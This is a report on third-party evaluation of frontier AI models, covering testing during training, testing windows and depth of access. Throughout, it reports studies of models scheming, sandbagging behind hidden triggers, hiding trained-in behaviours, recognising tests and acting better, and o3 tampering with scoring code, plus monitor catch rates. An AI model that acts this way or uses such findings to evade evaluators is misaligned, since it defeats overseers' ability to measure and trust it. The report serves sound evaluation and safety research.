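Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, published on 5 July 2026, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, makes a broader case for examining models during training, focused on scheming. Apollo reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and if nobody can understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A finished model might meet both conditions, but the same model halfway through training might still be careless or might still write down its plans in a readable form.

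Developers could also remove the evidence unintentionally, for example by training a model on nicer-looking reasoning after staff notice alarming passages in its chain of thought. One such correction may be reasonable, but Apollo argues that the result of many is hard to distinguish from that of directly training the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Apollo therefore wants developers to log what they saw during training and how they responded, and to share the log with outside reviewers, redacted if necessary. It admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

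Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It says that nobody has yet seen a true schemer emerge outside experiments, and that one that did might be undetectable from the start. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. The mechanism it describes is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it from beginning to end. The July incident supports part of Apollo's case, since behaviour that mattered later did first appear in training. But those agents were cheating on a test rather than hiding a long-term goal, and much of their reasoning about the cheating was easy to read.

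### Reasons for caution about early checkpoints

An early checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, as ARC's versions of GPT-4 were, so an early test does harm if the developer treats a low score as clearance. A high score is more useful, because if a checkpoint can carry out a dangerous task halfway through training, the finished model probably can too, and the developer has gained some weeks to prepare.

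Early results on behaviour are harder to interpret, whether they look good or bad. A model may deceive its users for a while and then stop because training has fixed the fault, as intended. Apollo accepts this, and says that a rise and fall in ordinary deception or disobedience is less likely to indicate competent scheming. It would focus on other signs, such as seeking power, or behaving well in training only to avoid being changed.

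Giving testers access also creates security risks. Sharing the weights creates another copy that someone might steal, but most testers work through an API and receive only the model's output. Apollo concedes that the raw chain of thought is valuable in bulk, because a competitor could train its own model on it. It proposes that evaluators work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how much data they can take away. That seems a reasonable way to prevent copying, but it does less to prevent misuse of helpful-only versions, which Transformer points out a malicious insider could use in an attack. Each additional tester with access to such a version adds an account that someone could abuse or break into.

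Tests can also be dangerous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that the July break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI's two outside partners had their own incidents with lowered safeguards. A developer that ran hacking tests on every checkpoint with the filters off would create more chances for another escape. This is probably the best reason not to test everything sooner. It is also a reason to check how a new checkpoint behaves on harmless but impossible tasks, under close monitoring, before running hacking tests on it.

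### A schedule for testing during training

The two sides disagree less than it appears, because the objections apply mainly to long, hands-on tests of early checkpoints. Short automated tests avoid most of these objections. Apollo suggests that an outside evaluator supply a fixed set of tests, and the developer run them on its own checkpoints and return the full transcripts. No outsider needs access to the model, and the tests run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo thinks developers could try this right away, although it would prefer direct access through an API so evaluators could follow up on anything strange.

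If the developer runs the tests, the evaluator must hand over the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, including test questions that developers have not seen. Sharing these questions is riskier during training, when a leaked question could end up in the training data, so an evaluator would be wise to keep some back for the final version.

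The next decision is when closer testing should begin. METR's minimum, a test before widespread internal use, was sensible in 2025, but it would have missed the model behind the July incident because hardly anyone at OpenAI used that model. UK AISI has proposed testing a model when it overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, regardless of how many people use it and even if it is still in training. Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a similar rule internally, requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers could use the same threshold to decide when to invite outsiders to test a model they have no plans to sell.

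At that point outside testers would need a helpful-only version to test capability. To test alignment, they would need the configuration that staff actually use. Shortly before release, they would need the product itself to test its safeguards. They would also need a list of changes and would briefly rerun the earlier tests. If the scores have changed, testers have to repeat the full tests and the release may have to wait. UK AISI would also test again after release when the developer makes a significant change, such as connecting the model to web search or letting customers fine-tune it.

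This schedule demands more of evaluators, who, according to Axios, already struggle with the pace of releases and the cost of computing. Automated tests would do some of the work, but people still have to read the transcripts. The schedule also depends on developers being candid about the models they are building. OpenAI would have had to tell outside testers in May or June that the July research model existed for them to test it in time.

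## How many days does a useful test take?

Published testing windows for frontier models range from three working days to about four weeks, and many last about a week. Whether a week is enough depends mostly on how long the test's tasks are and whether the evaluator already has the right tests.

### Documented testing windows

Many of the figures in the table come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled it with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. Most of the other figures come directly from evaluators or from OpenAI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the kinds of access an evaluator can receive, gives the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

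| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR, miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | miclchen |
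| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to draft report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
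| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio, OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR |

These windows may not be typical, because the table includes only tests with published lengths. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, gives no dates for its access. Undisclosed windows could be longer or shorter.

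Evaluators also don't spend all of their access period testing. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming, according to miclchen. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days over Easter, six of them weekdays. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

### Where the days go

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. A day later it got a connection that showed the model's reasoning, but without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer does not store what testers send. METR's scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) also normally used an option that OpenAI's interface lacked. The agent therefore used more tokens per action, and METR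 raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest yet.

A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. By then METR had used eight of its ten days. It collected its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

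Evaluators also have to find out why runs fail. METR read many failed attempts by the early checkpoint and identified seven faulty tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and others that required tools the agent did not have. Excluding those tasks raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This did not change METR's conclusion, but METR had to check the failures to know that.

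METR tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, to elicit better performance from the model. Both seemed to make it perform worse, but problems with METR's infrastructure prevented it from running them on exactly the same tasks, and METR did not complete a fair comparison during the assessment.

Reading transcripts had a larger effect on the result. METR had GPT-5 search 385 runs for cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27, and staff who read them decided that 14 were real cases. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. The automated search flagged seven of them for possible sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms.

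Evaluators can collect much of the human data they need for comparison before they have the model. METR already had estimates of how long its tasks take people, mostly from contractors who had completed them. SecureBio compares models with specialists who have answered some of the same questions. A human uplift study can't be prepared as fully in advance because its participants have to use the new model.

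Writing up the results and having the company review them take further days. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November. The developer also needs time to act on the findings. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release, according to miclchen, so even with that unusually long window, OpenAI had less than a week to respond to a bad result.

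### How longer tasks lengthen a test

A simple calculation shows why a week may be enough for one test and much too short for another. Suppose an evaluator has 170 tasks, the number METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and gives the model six attempts at each, for a total of 1,020 runs. The developer allows 40 runs at once. An automated monitor flags 7 per cent of them, as METR's did, and two people read the 71 flagged transcripts for eight hours a day. Apart from the number of tasks and the share flagged, these figures are assumptions.

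| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Time to complete all runs | 25.5 hours | 8.5 days |
| Time to read one flagged transcript | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Time for two people to read all 71 | 2.2 working days | 8.9 working days |

If the reading begins after the runs finish, the short tasks take a little over three days and the long tasks more than 17. If a bug forces the evaluator to start again, both figures double, so the short test still fits into a week but the long one takes about five weeks. These figures exclude setup, elicitation and writing the report.

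More computing power helps only up to a point. With 80 runs at once, the long runs would finish in just over four days, but the reading would take as long as before. More computing power also can't shorten a single long run. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-5.5 sustained research into software vulnerabilities for several days at a time. An evaluator with three working days, as UK AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6, would struggle to repeat one such run, let alone enough to estimate how often the model succeeds.

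UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the same system card, illustrates the problem of small samples. The model completed the institute's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best result for any model was three in ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in ten runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the two models might be equally good. With ten successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to roughly 5 to 18 per cent, but the test would use ten times as many tokens. Longer attempts might also change the results, because performance was still improving when attempts reached the institute's token limit.

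### What short windows have cost

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, 12 days after Apollo first received a checkpoint. According to Anthropic's system card, which miclchen quotes, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments. Apollo has since indicated that it had fewer than 12 days for testing.

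Apollo's decision meant that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's formal judgement on scheming, but this was better than publishing a reassuring result Apollo did not trust. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already faced this difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After less than a week with that model, it was concerned that the low rates of deception might reflect evaluation awareness. Faster computers or more runs of existing tests would not have solved the problem with Opus 4.6, because Apollo needed to develop new experiments.

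TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's* quotes METR's published report on o3, which said METR had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, so its measurement of o3's ability, a time horizon of about an hour and a half, was more likely to be too low than too high.

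METR still found in that time that o3 sometimes tried to cheat, in about 1 per cent of all attempts according to OpenAI's summary. In one task, speeding up a piece of code, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the functions that measured the running time. METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging, but warned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it.

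This fits the view of Charnock and colleagues that evaluators given one to three weeks often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They say there is usually too little time to design new methods, build scaffolds suited to the model or repeat failed tests. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. A direct test would be to give two equally skilled teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare what they find.

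Some conclusions need less time than others. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5, which it had studied for three weeks that summer. Counting every successful cheat as legitimate and dropping the faulty tasks raised the model's estimated time horizon only to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered horizons below 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. An error of an hour or two would not have changed that conclusion, but it could for a model close to 20 hours.

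### The 20-business-day benchmark

Two documents from 2025 suggest allowing at least 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice, which applies to the developers that have signed it, calls that minimum appropriate for most systemic risks (its term for the gravest, widest-reaching dangers) and most evaluation methods. The voluntary AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least that long to complete the stages of an evaluation of a "substantially novel" system. Both passages appear in miclchen's list.

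Hardly any of the documented testing windows come close to the benchmark. METR's work on o3 lasted 15 working days at most. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that might have met the benchmark, because 20 weekdays passed between METR's first access on 10 July and the day before release. It is not publicly known whether METR kept its access throughout that period, and METR had shared preliminary results after 17 of those days.

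The number seems reasonable for a new model and a demanding test. In the calculation above, the long tasks took more than 17 days, not counting setup or writing. AEF-1's restriction to novel systems is sensible because an evaluator that has recently tested a close predecessor can reuse much of its work. But a new version number is a poor guide to how novel a model is, and the developer may not know either until someone has tested it. A fixed number of days will also allow less testing as models take on longer tasks. Human uplift studies may already need more than 20 days.

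### The developers' case for shorter tests

For a developer, four weeks is a large part of the time between releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so waiting 20 business days for outside tests of the finished model would have taken up two-fifths of that period. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers also have to assign staff to oversee the evaluators, and that a 20-day test leaves more time for the model to drift from the tested version.

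Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access would help defenders strengthen their systems. The company has a commercial interest in that argument. The argument may still be right, but it relies on a judgement about what the model can do, which outsiders need time to check.

A four-week test does not have to delay a release by four weeks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before launch, while OpenAI still had work of its own to do. Releasing a model in stages also gives testers extra time at little commercial cost. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview before making the model more widely available. However, people in the preview have the model while its safeguards are still being tested.

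### Ways to save time

Some of the delay comes before testing begins. An evaluator with standing access, meaning a contract and a working connection that carry over from one model to the next, can start its automated tests when a new checkpoint appears. Charnock and colleagues suggest that both sides follow a common standard to reduce time spent negotiating terms, and that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

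Preparing tests in advance saves more time. SecureBio could fit its tests of GPT-5.5 into eight days because it had already written the questions and collected the experts' answers. It also plans to rerun them on the released model, which OpenAI says differs slightly from the checkpoints SecureBio tested.

However, evaluators may need to revise even prepared tests after running them. When METR excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from its results, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator in this position might want to rewrite the tasks and run them again. That takes time even if the original suite was ready on the first day.

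AI models can do much of the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In the calculation above, two people would need about 128 working days to read every transcript from the long tasks and nine to read only the flagged ones. The savings depend on how much the monitor misses. On earlier examples, METR's monitor caught 95 per cent of known cheating but only 79 per cent of artificial cases of sandbagging, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts it doesn't flag.

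Developers can automate testing on a scale that few outsiders could afford. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks (those that work across many kinds of request) in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 29 days on 1,000 of them.

When time is still short, evaluators have to choose which tests to run. According to UK AISI, INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, advises them to start by working out which results matter for a decision. For a minor update, that may mean running a few prepared tests and comparing the results with the previous model's. For a model that behaves in an unfamiliar way, it may mean designing a new experiment instead, as Apollo wanted to do with Opus 4.6. In that case, a developer could help most by telling the evaluator about the behaviour as soon as its own staff notice it, so that the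 evaluator can start designing the experiment before the testing window opens.

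## How deep must access to the model go?

Testers can measure much of what a model can do by sending it prompts and reading its replies. They need deeper access when a low score might come from suppressed ability, or when the model might be behaving well because it recognises the test. Researchers disagree about how much deeper that access must go, and experiments comparing kinds of access do not all support the same conclusion.

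### From prompts to weights

A tester with access only to prompts and outputs can run question sets and agent tasks and try to get round refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also claims that black-box results are easier to interpret, because the replies are what the system would produce in practice and nobody has to interpret its inner workings. But testers learn only about the prompts they try. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

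Seeing the full chain of thought helps a tester work out why a model failed. When a model gives a wrong answer about a virus, its chain of thought may show bad reasoning or a statement that it should not help.

Token probabilities make measurements more precise. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one, and an interface can return those probabilities with the text. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time. A tester who asks ten times and counts the right answers gets an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, but a tester who sees the probabilities can read the figure from one reply. The probabilities help less when a model reasons at length first, because the probability of its final answer depends on its reasoning, which varies from one reply to the next.

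Testers who have a version of the model without refusals and filters can measure ability that the public version would withhold, and can test each layer of protection separately. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details such as the scores the filters assigned. However, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse explicitly could lead it to underperform covertly instead.

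Fine-tuning can help testers check for hidden abilities. The tester sends example questions and answers, the developer's servers train a copy of the model on them, and the tester then questions the copy. If the copy scores much higher after training on only a few examples, the original model probably already had the ability. OpenAI has long sold such a service for GPT-3.5, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Testers would need a version that also accepts hazardous examples.

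Access to activations lets testers look for information that does not appear in the model's output. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that learns which internal patterns accompany, for example, honest and dishonest answers. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with a concept, then see how its behaviour changes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A tester who can only prompt the model might find no pandering in its replies. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if a classifier could not tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, because a model can't tailor its answers to information it does not represent internally.

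Testers who hold the weights can do all of this without asking anyone, but they gain little else. When Casper and colleagues sorted testing techniques by the access each requires, only copying the weights required unrestricted access to them. Everything else could in principle run on the developer's servers through a flexible enough interface, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access. They acknowledge that designing such an interface to be both secure and useful is still a research problem.

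### Access levels and the EU code

The usual labels for access are imprecise. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning on a tester's own examples as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box access (limited access to a model's internals). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups it with training data and company documents as "outside-the-box" access. Readers of a system card that mentions only "grey-box testing" therefore can't be sure what the tester could do.

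Charnock and colleagues try to fix this by separately describing access to the model, information about it, and time. They then combine these into three access levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any examples, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning objectives, full access to the filters |
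| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
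| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the match in the table is the group's interpretation. The group regards AL1 as the minimum that signatories must provide. The 20-business-day requirement alone would rule out nearly every published test.

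The group considers developers clearly able to provide AL2, since companies have at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling. It knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. It also doubts that developers can substitute one kind of access for another. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, but evaluators generally need more time to use deeper access, and documentation, however thorough, would not make a hidden trigger easy to find with prompts alone.

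### The case against relying on prompts

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for a rigorous audit, even of a model that the public will use only through prompts. Any finite set of prompts may miss a failure, and the results depend on the tester's guesses about what to ask. A developer who knows the questions could also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because its explanations often differ from what produced the answers.

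They add that attackers already benefit from white-box methods. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used the gradients of an open-weight model to find prompts that broke it, then tried those prompts on the closed models. This partly undermines the argument, since the researchers found the faults without the closed models' weights. The group also concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written with human guidance are among the most effective.

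Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They establish that deeper access gives testers more methods, but only experiments can show whether testers find more problems by using them.

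### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons. They took a small Llama 3 model that scored 70 per cent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove such knowledge. The best version from each method scored between 24 and 32 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. The researchers then attacked these versions with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, which alters a model's activations or weights.

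The best prompts raised the scores only to between 27 and 39 per cent. The best tampering brought seven of the eight versions back to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth reached 36 per cent, but its training had badly damaged its ability to write fluently. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 training steps.

A tester who could only prompt these models would have concluded that most of them had lost the knowledge. That conclusion would have been nearly correct for customers who could only prompt the model, but badly wrong for anyone who stole it or could fine-tune it. Fine-tuning also tended to recover more knowledge than the best prompts did, so Che and colleagues suggest using it as a cautious estimate of what attackers might achieve with prompts that nobody has invented yet.

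Sixteen steps of fine-tuning seem too few to have taught the models enough biology to return almost to the original score, even though some of the fine-tuning used biology papers. Better reasons for caution are that the model had only eight billion parameters and that recalling a fact for a multiple-choice test is much easier than working through a long task.

### Auditing games

The models in that experiment scored lower because of deliberate unlearning. In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, giving teams different access to a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the way training had rewarded the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate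 the effect of access from that of skill.

UK AISI staff and outside collaborators set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger, so they did badly on tests they could pass. One underperformed on many tasks and the other only on hacking tasks. The remaining three were harmless, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead a tester. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, so it could lose by raising false alarms as well as missing sandbaggers.

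In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes on the activations. It correctly classified one of the five models. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it said it would deploy was one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits, and the team did not trust the probes.

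In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training one sandbagger on a single correct answer raised its scores so sharply that the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. The team also cleared one harmless model, but it became less confident that the model it had caught earlier was sandbagging, and finished with two correct out of five. It had run out of time to train the earlier sandbagger on the hacking tasks. Later analysis suggested that one demonstration would have restored that model's performance on those tasks too.

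Fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in score does not prove that a model was hiding capabilities. This hardly matters for a capability test, because the developer needs to know how dangerous the model could be, and the higher score is the relevant measure regardless of why the first score was lower.

The result has limits, most of which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Training helped only when the demonstration came from the task on which the model was underperforming, so a tester needs correct solutions to the dangerous tasks. In the game, a stronger model supplied these, but people would have to write them for the most capable model in the world. The rules allowed the red team to train its models against black-box tests but not against white-box detectors, which favours methods that need deeper access in any comparison. Models with an implanted trigger may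 also be easier to unlock than a model that had developed goals that led it to underperform.

Two later studies disagree about how dependable fine-tuning is. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven models with similar triggers and found that altering their activations recovered 90 to 101 per cent of the hidden ability on new questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random alterations of the same kind, made as a check, recovered nothing.

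By contrast, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes cases in which prompts beat fine-tuning. One model with a trigger scored 58 per cent when the prompt contained five worked examples. After fine-tuning, it averaged 39 or 28 per cent, depending on the method, and scores varied widely between trials. A version of the same model, whose ability the researchers had suppressed with another kind of training, scored 27 per cent with the five examples and 55 to 58 per cent after fine-tuning. A tester who doesn't know how an ability was hidden should therefore try both prompting and fine-tuning and report the highest score.

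### Finding hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour is harder to test for than the hidden ability in these studies, because the tester does not know what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

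The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to activations. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools helped a little on the models that were easiest to audit, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models trained more effectively not to confess. Steering the models towards honesty did worst, at 22.3 per cent, and often made them confess to faults they did not have.

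This counts against the view that deeper access automatically means better testing. But it doesn't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough, because the best tools needed control over how text reaches the model, which a chat window does not offer. The investigator was also a small model that had difficulty interpreting noisy readings of the activations, and human specialists might have learned more from them. The readings did help in one case, where the investigator found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a tool that sorts activations into recognisable concepts. With each of two tools that had no access to activations, it found the opposition in 15 runs.

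### Evaluation awareness

All the games assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, unless someone has trained it to behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise tests. If they then behave better, their replies no longer show what they would produce in practice, and black-box results lose the advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims for them.

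Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, conducted with OpenAI, in which o3 took covert actions less often when its chain of thought mentioned being in a test. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

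Apollo cites evidence from Anthropic that models do not always write down their suspicions of being tested, so reading the chain of thought is not enough. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test 0.8 per cent of the time, while tools that read its activations detected unwritten signs of suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. With a newer method that translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found such signs in 16 per cent of the cases where the model had written nothing about a test.

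Apollo concludes that evaluators of deception and loss of control need access to the model's raw chain of thought and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for steerable endpoints, which let outsiders weaken the internal patterns linked to test recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive equivalent access whenever a developer has used such a method itself, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it.

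This last demand seems the hardest to refuse. If a company cites steering results as evidence that its model behaves well even when it does not detect that it is being tested, outsiders who cannot steer the model cannot check the claim themselves. The o3 result also supports Apollo's claim that testing with prompts alone can mislead.

Access to activations would not settle the question either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) separately studied what models represent internally about being tested, what they write about it, and what happens when researchers steer them. They found that the results of these three approaches can differ. A probe may detect that a model has recognised a test without showing that this affected its behaviour. They also examined checkpoints of the Olmo models and found test recognition even before the models had learned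 to act as assistants. It increased during fine-tuning on examples and then stayed stable.

Steering results can be ambiguous. If a model misbehaves more after an evaluator suppresses its recognition of the test, the evaluator may have revealed its true tendencies or just disrupted it. The false confessions in the AuditBench experiments show that disruption is a real danger. Evaluators can partly control for it by steering in random directions of the same strength, much as the grafting study used random alterations as a control. They can also make tests harder to recognise, which requires no access to activations. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to measure how recognisable individual tests are.

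### Theft and misuse

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone could misuse a model without refusals, and deeper access could expose the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients could reveal more, perhaps even some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

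Keeping the weights on the developer's servers removes the simplest way to steal the model, but not every way. Casper and colleagues point out that a small part of the weights would be nearly useless to a thief, while some internal readings could allow someone to reconstruct the model without receiving the weights. A rule against sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which a developer could object to a particular request and someone else would settle the dispute.

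Both groups think developers can handle most of the risk with ordinary precautions, including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of each tester's activity, and secure rooms for the most sensitive work. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be the greater danger to its trade secrets, because competitors regularly recruit them. That comparison is fair for know-how but less reassuring about the weights, since a stolen copy can't be recalled.

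### Substitutes for handing over the weights

Fine-tuning through an interface is the simplest substitute for direct access to the weights, because the evaluator can choose the examples and see the results while the weights stay with the developer. It would have been enough for the fine-tuning in the sandbagging game. However, the evaluator must show the developer its examples, which may include solutions to dangerous tasks.

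The developer can run experiments on activations to the evaluator's specification. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors get full access to a mock version of the model and its data, write and debug their tests on it, and then submit the tests to be run on the real model. An evaluator could specify a steering experiment this way, including the random controls. The method suits tests that can be planned in advance better than open-ended investigation, because every new idea requires another request, and the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the right model and returned all the results.

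Outsiders can review a developer's work when it is too expensive for them to repeat, as they did with OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI had found that the model as released fell below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that even the versions fine-tuned for biology and hacking did worse than o3, a closed model that was below the threshold.

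Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the model's attempts and details of its training with outside reviewers. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety advisory group. OpenAI had required each recommendation to concern better elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data the company could obtain.

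This kind of review can reveal that a method is weak, but not what a stronger one would have found. METR also had no chance to pursue ideas that would have taken longer than 14 days. For this question, the review was probably still better than an independent attempt with far less computing power, which would have underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in a similar way. In 2025, it saw the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, received written answers, and interviewed key employees. This kind of review is good for finding gaps in an argument but poor for finding behaviour that the company's staff have missed, because nobody outside the company is examining the model.

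### Matching access to the question

The evidence supports giving testers different access depending on the question they are trying to answer, as the table shows. The third column gives the main reason to doubt a reassuring result.

| Question | Access that usually suffices | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Can customers get past the safeguards? | Prompts and outputs of the finished product | Nobody may have tried the prompt that works |
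| What can the model do when it tries? | A version without refusals or filters, with the raw chain of thought | The model may be underperforming without saying so |
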